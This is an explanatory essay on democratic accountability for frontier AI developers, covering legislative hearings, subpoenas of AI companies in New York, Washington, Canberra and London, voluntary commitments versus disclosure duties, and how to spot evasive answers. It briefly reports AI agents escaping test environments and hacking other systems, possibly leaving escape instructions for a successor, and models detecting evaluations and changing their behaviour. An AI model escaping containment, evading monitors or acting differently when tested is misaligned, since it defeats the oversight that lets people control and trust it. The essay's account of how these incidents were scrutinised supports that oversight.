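# Holding frontier AI developers to democratic account: hearings, disclosure duties and voluntary commitments

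## What accountability requires, and who can demand it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the term covers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and also Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceXAI in some news reports). In most respects these companies owe the public no more explanation than other commercial software companies do, but their own leaders think their technology could do far greater harm. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025 put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at one in four, and Musk warned in a 2023 television interview that the technology might destroy civilisation. Legislatures, regulators and campaigners have been trying to make the companies explain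 what they do and bear consequences for it, which is usually called accountability, though people use the word loosely.

### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or good government in general, so nobody could establish whether a given organisation was accountable. Bovens proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor owes the account to, such as a parliamentary committee, a court, an audit office or even a single journalist.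 Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits a company just as well.

Bovens's definition of accountability excludes merely publishing information, because a company can do that without any particular body examining it, and consulting people before a decision, because nobody has yet had to justify anything. Scholars disagreed about whether the forum hearing the account needs some sanction behind it. Bovens thought it did, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes being held to account from giving a courtesy briefing. He counted a fine as a consequence, but also the reputational damage of having to answer in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequence itself; audit offices, for example, mostly expose problems and leave the remedy to parliament.

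In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken out of their test environments during security tests and hacked into other companies' systems. Twenty-nine members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask how it monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, Reuters). Another letter, from 22 members, went to Anthropic. The letter to OpenAI contained 23 questions to be answered by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One of them was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape.

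OpenAI had supplied some information, and a forum was questioning it. The lawmakers had reason to want more than the company had volunteered, since a Reuters report they cited said that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. But the signatories were Democrats in a House with a Republican majority, and, as Stanciuc pointed out, only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could get the chief executives under oath. Johnson told CNN in September that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), which also reported that there was no agreement in Congress about regulation. Without the majority, the letter-writers could threaten little beyond bad publicity. On Bovens's definition that is still accountability, but a thin form of it.

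The letters went to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to Amodei. Writing to chief executives is the normal way to deal with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider can rarely tell who did what. Questioning the person at the top avoids having to work this out, but that person may know much less about a failed test than the engineers who ran it.

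### The forums

Several kinds of body can question frontier developers, and their powers differ greatly. The table covers the United States, where most of these companies are based, though the row on regulators applies more widely.

| Forum | What it can compel | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Sworn testimony and documents, by subpoena | In Congress the majority party largely decides when to use it |
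| City council | Testimony and documents, if local law grants the power | A company can stay away and leave the city to go to court |
| State attorney general | Documents and answers in an investigation | Penalties need a breach of existing law |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute provides, from reports to product recalls | Without a statute it depends on cooperation |
| Court | Evidence in a case, then payment or a change of conduct | Somebody has to bring the case |
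| Investors | Regular financial and risk disclosures, if the company is listed | Securities law protects shareholders, and other people only by accident |
| Voters | Nothing from the company directly | They act through the officials they elect |

A New York City Council hearing on AI safety tested the council's powers on 5 October 2026. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took part. Musk's company SpaceX received a subpoena and replied that it wanted to work with the city, but did not attend, and the city is pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Council Speaker Julie Menin said the city had stepped in because the federal government was content to let AI companies regulate themselves.

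Regulators vary most in their powers. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that contains AI, or withdraw its authorisation. Rost (2026) explains in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, cannot demand a model for testing or stop a release, so it relies on whatever access companies grant.

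An audit office can sometimes investigate without being given access. *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (Tom's Guide, 2026) covers a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on its covert tests of four public chatbots. Their safeguards held at first, but within 12 hours all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. The office can establish such facts but has no power to punish the companies, so any consequences will have to come from another body, much as Bovens described. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings in the new Congress.

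Investors and voters gained influence late in the year. Anthropic became a listed company in mid-November, in the largest stock-market debut in history. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public worry about AI had made safety legislation more likely. Investors and voters want different things, an instance of what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which each forum judges by its own standard. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where rivals are months apart. A safety regulator would probably approve of the delay, but a shareholder might not.

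### Why these companies are hard to question

Most large companies know more about their products than the people questioning them. With frontier AI the gap is wider, but the companies don't fully understand their models either. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that with the models "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Testing gives only limited assurance. Rost cites research in which models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and changed their behaviour accordingly, and he adds that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An outside expert with full access to a model could therefore still be unsure what it will do in use. Outside testing is also slow. When the covert chatbot tests became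 public, OpenAI replied that the auditors had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer, which readers could not check from the audit itself.

Much of the risk also arises before anyone outside the company can see the model, so a forum that waits for a product launch would miss it. The July break-ins happened during testing. The government's auditors could examine products on sale by posing as customers, but they could not inspect a training run that way. Amodei's November proposals show how early the important decisions now come. He wanted Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, in case the technology began to improve itself beyond human control.

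National borders also make accountability harder. A developer can offer one model in dozens of countries under a single safety policy, but each parliament can mostly summon only people within its own borders. Britain's institute cannot legally compel a company to provide a model, and, as Rost notes, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company declines. Governments set up an international network of such institutes in 2024 to coordinate testing, but the network weakened after the United States withdrew from joint testing.

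### Promises, disclosure duties and rules on conduct

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a power company's network. A public promise to hold back such a model is a voluntary commitment. No law requires the developer to make the promise, and usually none requires the developer to keep it, so the developer can rewrite it the week before launch. A disclosure requirement would oblige the developer to publish the finding or report it to an authority, but the developer could then lawfully release the model. Only a rule on conduct would restrict the release itself, by forbidding it until certain safeguards are in place or by letting an authority stop it.

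It is easy to mistake one kind of arrangement for another. The safety commitments from seven AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023 looked official because the government was involved, but they were promises. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, doubted at the time how much force they would have without new legislation. The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 is also a set of promises. It provides for internal and external auditors, but AP describes it as voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure requirement. It makes developers report incidents but gives the state no authority over releases. Amodei has asked Congress to give the government the power to halt a dangerous model, which would be a rule on conduct.

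In Bovens's terms, a disclosure requirement secures the information and penalizes silence, but it does not punish the reported conduct. It can still influence conduct because, as Bovens observes, actors often anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust beforehand. A company that knows it must report a break-in, for example, has some reason to prevent one. A rule on conduct also gives the forum a standard to judge by.

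### Applying the definition to the laboratories

Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, has tested the companies' promises against Bovens's conditions. He compared six approaches to governing AI: sentencing software in American courts, the FDA's regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, Britain's institute, the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, and nuclear inspections, which are a proposed model for AI. He rated each on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. On accountability, he rated the FDA and the nuclear inspectors strong, and only the voluntary commitments failing. Those commitments are the White House promises of 2023, a further set from a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the safety frameworks in which developers set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

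Rost found that none of Bovens's three conditions for accountability is met. Outsiders learn only what the laboratories choose to disclose, laboratories don't have to justify their safety decisions to any forum, and nobody can impose consequences for a bad decision. He cites two events for which no outside body could demand an explanation. In mid-2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its safety framework in ways that outside observers regarded as weaker, a reading for which Rost cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

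Rost alone devised the framework, chose the cases and assigned the ratings, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. He also concedes that six cases cannot show whether the poor result arises because frontier models are too capable for their overseers or because voluntary schemes are weak by design. His verdict on information seems harsher than his criteria allow. Under those criteria, reliance on self-reporting is "strained", and "failing" applies only where there is no outside information, no competent forum or no consequences. Laboratories do report on themselves, however selectively. The overall rating still holds, because one missing condition is enough to fail, and it is hard to dispute that no body can penalise a broken promise.

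Rost's claim that no forum exists needs more caution now, because his evidence runs only to early 2026 and New York's council has since questioned four of the companies. The council could ask them about their promises, but that doesn't mean it had the power to enforce them.

### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies
- November 2023: Britain founds its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute
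- May 2024: companies make the Seoul commitments
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 revokes earlier federal AI safety requirements
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs Senate Bill 53
- 1 January 2026: Senate Bill 53 takes effect
- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the break-ins during testing
- 10 August 2026: House Democrats write to both companies
- September 2026: President Trump and six executives sign the voluntary accord
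- 5 October 2026: New York City Council hearing
- 3 November 2026: US midterm elections
- 30 November 2026: Amodei and OpenAI's leaders publish essays calling for limits on AI development
- 1 December 2026: House committee leaders question Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia, in private
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies in public to the Senate Banking Committee, an appearance covered in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)

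## Getting executives to appear

Most executives who testify before a legislature do so by invitation. A committee writes to the company, and the company's government-affairs staff negotiate the date and the witness without anyone mentioning compulsion. If the company declines or stalls, the committee can write again with a deadline, warn that a subpoena will follow, issue one, and as a last resort ask a court or the full chamber to enforce it. Members usually hope to stop well before going to court, because losing there would make the committee's next invitation easier to ignore.

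### Who can take each step

| Step | US Congress | New York City Council | UK select committee | Australian Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation, or written request with a deadline | Committee chair; other members can only write letters | Speaker or committee chair | Committee, through its chair | Committee, through its chair or secretary |
| Threat of a subpoena | Chair, if the votes are there | Speaker | Committee | Committee |
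| Subpoena or summons | Committee majority, or the chair where the committee has delegated the power | Committee, its chair or, under state law, any member | Committee vote | Committee decision |
| Enforcement | Usually a vote of the full chamber, then prosecutors or a court | State Supreme Court, at the council's request | House of Commons | Senate |

The minority party in Congress has little power to make executives appear. All committee chairs come from the majority, and they decide which hearings to hold. House committees issue subpoenas by majority vote, and most delegate that power to their chair at the start of each two-year Congress. Many Senate committees require the chair to get either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote before issuing a subpoena. Once a House committee has scheduled a hearing, its minority members can insist on a day for witnesses they choose,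 but they can't compel those witnesses to attend.

In Westminster and Canberra, members outside the governing party have more opportunity to call executives. British MPs elect select committee chairs from several parties, and non-government senators chair the Australian Senate's references committees, which run most of its inquiries. These chairs still need their committee's agreement to summon anyone. Committees in both countries normally invite witnesses first and summon them only if the invitation fails. In July 2011 Rupert Murdoch and his son James told a Commons committee that they could not answer questions about phone hacking on the date it wanted. The committee summoned them, and later that day both agreed to appear.

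New York law spreads the power more widely still. The city's charter lets any standing or special committee of the council require people to attend, examine them under oath and demand documents. The New York State Senate's *Summoning witnesses* sets out a state law that lets a committee's chairman "or any other member" subpoena witnesses. In *In re Smith* (1940), a witness objected that one member of a special committee could not use the powers of the whole committee, and the judge pointed out that the council had expressly given each member that authority. In *Herlands v. Surpless*, a ruling from the same period that survived two appeals, another New York judge said that courts should not tell the council how to use its subpoena power. A later court relied on that ruling in *Frank v. Balog*. In practice, the Speaker decides when the council uses the power.

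The charter limits the council to investigating the city's property, affairs and government, and matters connected with the council's own powers. A company in California or Texas could therefore argue that its safety tests are outside the council's authority.

### The New York subpoenas

Until September 2026, eight months into her term as the council's Speaker, Julie Menin had talked about subpoenas but issued none, according to City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). She did not issue one even when nobody from the mayor's administration attended an oversight hearing in August. Her predecessor, Adrienne Adams, faced calls to subpoena the police in 2023 but never did. A subpoena can damage relations with the mayor, and if a court throws it out, later ones look weaker. Menin did threaten the Department of Education with a subpoena in July, after waiting months for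 some contracts. Alex Camarda of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told City & State that the threat "can be more useful than the subpoena itself".

*New York City Council subpoenas Musk's SpaceXAI over AI safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that between 15 and 17 September Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company formed when Musk merged xAI with SpaceX. She asked them to take part in an AI hearing on 5 October and to reply by Friday 25 September. Meta accepted and promised to send a member of its senior leadership. Google and Anthropic declined, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI had not agreed either. Menin authorised subpoenas for all four companies that had not accepted, which the council would start serving at 9 a.m. on Monday 28 September.

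On the Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear. Anthropic confirmed late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI didn't answer, so Menin subpoenaed it on Monday, her first use of the power, as Tissera (2026) reported in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*.

Google and Anthropic had refused to appear, and both changed their minds within a weekend. It is hard to think of a reason other than the subpoenas. OpenAI may still have been choosing a witness and might have come without a subpoena. Menin's preparation probably also helped bring the companies in. She and a council attorney had written that the investigation would assess whether the risks of AI "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers", and the council published a set of AI bills on the day of the deadline. A company contesting the council's jurisdiction would have had to explain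 why a legislature considering those bills could not question the businesses they would regulate, though no court had to rule on that argument.

SpaceXAI held out longest. After it failed to appear on 5 October, the council gave formal notice that it would petition the State Supreme Court, New York's main trial court. The company then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* quotes Menin as saying this took two days. On 16 October, 18 days after the subpoena, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior director of global government affairs, answered questions from the council's technology committee by video.

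The council had therefore got a witness from all five companies without a court judgment, but it had not got Musk. The subpoena had asked for him or another representative of the AI business, so Castillo Madrid's appearance satisfied it. If the council had insisted on Musk, it might have faced a harder legal fight, because SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas and it is uncertain whether a city can force a particular executive to travel from another state. Accepting a substitute over video let the council avoid that question and still threaten subpoenas in future.

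### The House Democrats' letter

The Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, led by Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar, also wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson. They wanted public hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about what had caused the summer's security incidents, whether negligence had contributed, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also wanted the public to hear from independent experts.

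House Democrats had to ask Johnson for a hearing because the minority cannot call one itself, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Johnson needed a hearing less than most members did because he had already met Altman in June. He called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" framework for regulation.

Menin's letters a month later resembled Casar's, and two of the five companies refused her outright. Unlike Casar, she could follow up with more than a letter. Companies can legally ignore a letter like Casar's, but it can still be worth sending because it puts the questions on the public record, makes silence after the deadline a news story, and gives a future chair a ready list of subjects.

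Casar's party, the Democrats, won both chambers in November and will control the committees and the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The August letters will still have no legal force. House committees must first organise and adopt rules, and then a chair or a committee majority must issue a new demand. Casar will have to persuade a chair unless he becomes one. Republicans who want to question a developer will be able to send only non-binding requests.

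It is unclear how much of this power the new majority will use on frontier developers. Hendrix and Jackson keep a running list of investigations that members say they want. Many entries from late November concern Nvidia, its chief executive Jensen Huang and chips that reached China, while others concern surveillance contractors or Google's dealings with schools. Senator Hassan's planned hearings on AI safety will compete with all of these for staff and time. But if New York is any guide, a credible threat of a subpoena may persuade executives who could safely decline a Democratic invitation in 2026 to accept one in 2027, before anyone votes on a subpoena.

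### Witnesses abroad

British MPs ran into the territorial limit on their powers in 2018, after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Commons committee responsible for digital matters asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give evidence, but he declined and sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, complained that Schroepfer had not given full answers on about forty points, and warned that the committee would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered Britain.

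After Zuckerberg stayed away, the committee that November invited members of eight other parliaments to join it in London and question him together. He declined again, so they left an empty chair with his name on display and questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive. Yet in the spring Zuckerberg had testified to the US Congress and travelled to Brussels to meet leaders of the European Parliament, which could not compel him either. He may have thought that a body writing laws for the whole European Union was worth the trip but a single national committee was not. The British committee did obtain internal Facebook documents in November, by using its powers on Ted Kramer, an American businessman whose company was suing Facebook, while he was visiting London.

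Australia had a similar experience with AI companies in 2026. In late September, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got into a government health-statistics site, a Senate inquiry wrote to Altman and Amodei asking them to appear in Canberra on Thursday 1 October. A spokesperson for Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who led the inquiry, confirmed the requests on Sunday 27 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that both companies had declined the date by Monday.

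The companies blamed the short notice. The Russian-language article *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic received its invitation only at the end of the previous week, asked for a new date and offered to send staff from the United States and Australia instead of Amodei, and that OpenAI said it could not arrange its chief executive's travel in time. The Senate could not compel either man to appear while he was outside Australia.

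OpenAI did arrange for its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to fly to Sydney and testify on 6 October to a different body, a joint parliamentary committee on AI. The company may partly have been choosing its questioners, but the joint committee had been studying the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effect on national security, since August. Hanson-Young's inquiry had begun with the effects of AI and data centres on communities, industry, water and energy, and had turned to the breach only after the disclosure. It also gave poor notice. Menin gave the companies at least 18 days between her letters and the hearing, so they did not have that excuse. A committee that wants a witness from another continent should give at least 18 days' notice, offer a second date in the first letter, and say whether it will accept video.

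Australian senators can also summon a developer's local employees, who can't easily refuse but may have had no part in the decisions the senators want to ask about.

### Chief executive, specialist or policy officer

Legislators usually ask for the chief executive, who can promise on the spot to delay a release and can't blame a decision on someone more senior. The chief executive's name also attracts television coverage, and with it the reputational damage that Bovens counted as a consequence. When Altman did not go to Canberra, the senators lost the chance to question the person responsible for the whole company about the breach.

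Altman might not have been the best person to explain it. An agent's escape from a test can depend on how someone configured a network or which teams received which alerts, and the engineer who ran the test can answer follow-up questions about those details immediately. Specialists are also easier to get. Each company has only one chief executive, dozens of legislatures might want that person, and a committee that refuses anyone else may wait months while the evidence becomes outdated. Members also have less reason to make speeches when the witness is less famous.

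However, specialists seldom decide what happens to their findings. An engineer can describe the fault in a safeguard without knowing why managers released the model anyway, and may worry about losing their job if they answer honestly. British MPs thought Schroepfer a poor substitute for Zuckerberg even though he ran Facebook's engineering. But Zuckerberg was not very forthcoming when he appeared at hearings in Washington that April, repeatedly telling members that his staff would get back to them.

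Companies often offer a third kind of witness, a policy or government-affairs officer whose job is to deal with legislators. This officer will usually have neither run the test nor approved the release. Castillo Madrid, who held such a post, avoided the subject when council members raised the dismissal of a former employee turned whistleblower, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*. The reason to accept a policy officer is mostly that the company may otherwise send nobody. That reason is stronger after a company has defied a subpoena than at the start of negotiations.

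A committee can avoid some of this by listing subjects as well as names in its request. Under a similar rule in American civil courts, a litigant can list the topics on which it wants to question a company, and the company must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person to give the information it has. A legislative committee could ask in the same way for whoever ran a particular test, and for an executive who can defend the decision that followed. It could then call the chief executive only for questions those two could not settle.

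### Oath, audience and company

New York took its evidence under oath. British and Australian committees can also swear witnesses in but seldom do, and a witness who deliberately misleads a legislature can face penalties even without an oath. Still, when testimony is sworn, a company's lawyers go over it more closely, which should reduce outright falsehoods but may also make the answers vaguer. A private conversation like Altman's June meeting with Johnson may well be franker, but the public has no way to tell.

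Closed sessions have advantages that campaigners sometimes overlook. At a public House hearing, each member usually gets five minutes, and a practised witness can use up most of that time with one answer. In a transcribed interview, which is held in private with a full written record, committee lawyers can spend an hour on one subject with the documents in front of them. Some answers about AI incidents should also be given in private, because a precise account of how an agent broke out of a test could help others repeat it.

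The public learns nothing from a private interview until the committee releases the transcript, and the members in charge decide who may attend. Before House committees interviewed Huang in private on 1 December, Jim Himes, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, protested that the committee's Republican chairman had kept it out. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the interview but insisted, in a statement that Hendrix and Jackson reproduce, that it "should not replace a public hearing". An interview and a hearing work well together if the interview comes first, because members can then use their five minutes at the hearing on points they already know matter.

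Menin also called five companies to the same hearing, which gave her some leverage before anybody testified. Once Meta had accepted, its rivals could hardly call the request unreasonable, and SpaceXAI's absence on the day was conspicuous. Members could also put the same question to every company, as Menin did when she asked all four that attended for the same promise about models that fail a safety test. But the council sat as a Committee of the Whole, so all 51 members could take part, and it also heard whistleblowers and outside experts. That left little time for each company, even in a hearing that *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, from CBS News, puts at nearly ten hours. Competitors also have reason to keep technical details from one another, and a general answer about industry practice can hide a fault that only one company has.

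SpaceXAI avoided that comparison by refusing, but it may not have gained much. On 16 October the technology committee had only one developer to question. It also heard from Devin Kim, one of SpaceXAI's earliest employees, and Menin said Kim's testimony contradicted the company's.

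## Asking questions and recognising non-answers

A committee can get the witness it wanted and still learn very little. In November 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, and Owen Larter, who then worked on public policy at Microsoft. According to the committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked in one go whether recalling unsafe models was possible now, whether a company could stop an unsafe model spreading or recall it "like any product recall", and how that would work.

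Sherman never said whether Meta could recall Llama. He began, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used," then talked about checking models before release, Meta's guide for businesses that build on its models, the filters those businesses could add, and licence terms.

Meta let people download Llama and run it on their own computers, and it had no obvious way to switch those copies off. That was probably the true answer, and Sherman could have given it in a sentence. But Stowell's question was easy to evade because she had asked three things at once, about every model from every company, and hadn't said what would make a model unsafe. "It depends" was even accurate, since a company that runs a model only on its own servers can turn it off.

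### Writing a question whose answer can be judged

Stowell might have done better to ask something like, "If Meta decided today that Llama 2 was unsafe, could it disable the copies other people have already downloaded?" The witness can answer yes or no, because the question covers a single point about a named model at a stated time. If Sherman had talked about responsible use instead, everyone in the room would have noticed that he hadn't answered. Stowell could then have asked separately how many copies people had downloaded and what Meta would do about them.

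Words such as "safe", "recall" and "frontier" need a definition, or a witness can agree to almost anything. Sherman complained at the same session that "nobody can agree" on what a frontier model is. The company's own safety framework is the most convenient source of definitions. A member can ask whether a particular model crossed one of the framework's thresholds, and the company can hardly object to its own wording.

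Asking for dates and numbers also helps. A witness can answer "Do you take incidents seriously?" with a speech, but "On what date did your security team first learn of the break-in?" has one right answer, which somebody can later check against the records.

Some truthful answers to a yes-or-no question need a condition, so the chair can ask for the yes or no first and then allow a minute to explain it. A more serious problem is that a precise question permits a literal answer. A company asked whether its monitoring failed on 11 July can truthfully say no if it failed on the 12th. A sensible follow-up is a broader question, such as whether the company knows of monitoring failures at any other time that month.

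Witnesses can't use ignorance as an excuse when they have had written notice of a question. When Lord Foster asked Sherman whether Meta had trained its models on copyrighted data, Sherman said he was "not the right person" to address that, which may well have been true. If a committee sends its exact question some weeks ahead and asks for somebody who can answer it, the company must either find that person or explain why it didn't. Notice also gives the company's lawyers time to prepare an evasive reply, but the committee can read a written reply before the hearing and use the hearing to ask about what it leaves out.

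The House of Commons committee that questioned four developers on 13 October 2026 took this approach. According to Infobae, it had written to them on 22 September with ten questions on subjects including compulsory safety tests and whether the executives who approve a release should be personally responsible for it. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee also wanted written responses before the hearing. The developers had three weeks' notice, so their witnesses could not reasonably claim surprise.

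Good follow-up questions can draw a clear position out of a witness after a vague start. At the Lords session Baroness Harding asked Sherman whether he agreed that governments should regulate frontier models, and he said he broadly did, but he disliked licensing. She asked what rules without licences would look like. After he described some, she compared them to company accounts, which have to follow a clear standard but which the government does not sign off. "Yes, that is exactly right," said Sherman, and added that a regulator could come in afterwards and check. Harding had got Meta on the record in favour of agreed standards with outside inspection. Her question was a leading one, and he was probably happy to agree, but a later committee could hold him to the answer.

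### A working classification

The British psychologist Peter Bull spent decades working out how to tell whether a politician has answered an interviewer. He started from the kind of question asked. A yes-or-no question needs a yes or a no, a question beginning with "who" or "when" needs a name or date, and a question that offers alternatives needs a choice. Some replies fall between an answer and a non-answer, because the speaker answers only part of the question or hints at the answer. In a 1993 study of interviews from a British general election, Bull and Kate Mayer identified 30 ways Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock avoided replying, including attacking the question and complaining about the interviewer.

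Thirty categories are too many for a committee clerk. Seven will cover most of what happens at a hearing:

| Reply | How to recognise it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The witness gives the yes, no, name, date or number | Which document supports it |
| Partial | The witness answers for some cases, or one half of the question | The missing half, by itself |
| Deflection | The witness talks about a neighbouring topic | The same question, word for word |
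| Generality | The witness stays on the topic but says nothing that could turn out false | The same point about one named model or event |
| Refusal with a reason | The witness declines and explains why | Whether the reason would still apply in writing or in private |
| "I don't know" | The witness pleads ignorance | Who does know, or whether nobody does |
| Promise to follow up | The witness offers an answer later | A date, stated aloud for the record |

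Computer scientists have produced similar lists to train software to detect evasion. The most widely used dataset, CLARITY, which Thomas and colleagues released in 2024, was the basis of a task in SemEval-2026, a competition between research teams. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists CLARITY's nine labels in three groups. Only an explicit answer counts as a clear reply. Ambivalent replies are implicit, general or partial ones, along with dodging and deflection. Clear non-replies are declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification. *PolERo* (2026), which applies the scheme to Romanian presidents, defines dodging as ignoring the question altogether and deflection as shifting the focus to a different point. Thomas and colleagues split questions with several parts before labelling the answers, and a committee should do the same.

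None of the nine labels covers a promise to follow up. Such a promise is of little use to broadcasters, who seldom get a second interview, but a committee can put the question on notice and demand a written answer.

Politicians set a low standard for comparison. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites a finding by Bull and others that they clearly answer only 39–46% of questions in television interviews. The CLARITY dataset contains 3,756 pairs of questions and answers from White House interviews with presidents between 2006 and 2023. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), 31% of the responses are explicit answers, 21% are dodging and only 3% are claims of ignorance. The sample is less varied than its size suggests. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) found only 2,061 unique pairs after deleting duplicates,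 perhaps because several parts of one question share a single recorded answer. Presidents are also not under oath when they talk to journalists. The figures make it less surprising when an AI company's policy officer avoids a question, but they don't excuse it.

Bull drew on a theory by the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, who argued that people equivocate mainly when every direct answer would hurt them. If they are right, the questioner is partly responsible for the evasion, because even a normally honest witness will try to evade such a question. A committee that wants facts should therefore ask first for those that would harm the witness least.

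### Why audiences miss a dodge

Deflection often succeeds because listeners forget the question. Todd Rogers and Michael Norton reported four experiments on this in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). In a mock political debate, they paired a speaker's answer about health care with different questions. Listeners noticed the mismatch when the question was about terrorism, but when it was about illegal drugs, a related social problem, they often failed to notice and thought no worse of the speaker. Listeners also preferred a speaker who answered the wrong question fluently to one who answered the right question haltingly.

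Rogers and Norton thought that people watching a debate are mostly deciding whether they like the speaker. Participants were better at noticing dodges when they were told beforehand to judge the relevance of the answers, or when the question stayed on screen while the speaker talked. Any committee with a webcast could keep the question on screen at almost no cost. Staff with a transcript should do better than the participants, who watched short recordings with nothing at stake, but most voters will only see a clip.

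### New York, 5 October 2026

The companies sent four people to the New York City Council. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta worked on policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, ran Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

Menin asked all four to promise not to release a model that failed a safety test, whether the test was internal or came from outsiders the company had not chosen. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said that its evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments, and that it had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.

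This answer is a deflection of the sort that Rogers and Norton studied, although it sounds like a yes. A company can still consider a model safe after the model fails a test, because it thinks the test was badly designed or trusts some other safeguard. Menin's pledge was meant for that situation, and Dwyer left the decision with OpenAI. She could have refused on the respectable ground that a promise to obey any test by any outsider would let an incompetent tester block a harmless product. The council could then have asked which testers OpenAI would accept.

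Menin's wording contributed to the problem. She combined internal and external tests, and "fail" has no fixed meaning for the many evaluations that produce a score. She could have asked, "If a model crosses the highest danger threshold in your own framework and the safeguards listed there are not ready, will you withhold it?" She could then have asked an equivalent question about a named outside institute. Dwyer was quite direct about regulation. She acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe, and said that OpenAI supported regulation of frontier models.

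Menin got no direct response when she asked about legal liability for models that cause serious financial harm or death, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Friend did tell the hearing that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That would be too general as an answer about liability, since it doesn't settle whether the developer, the business using the model or the person typing the instructions has to pay.

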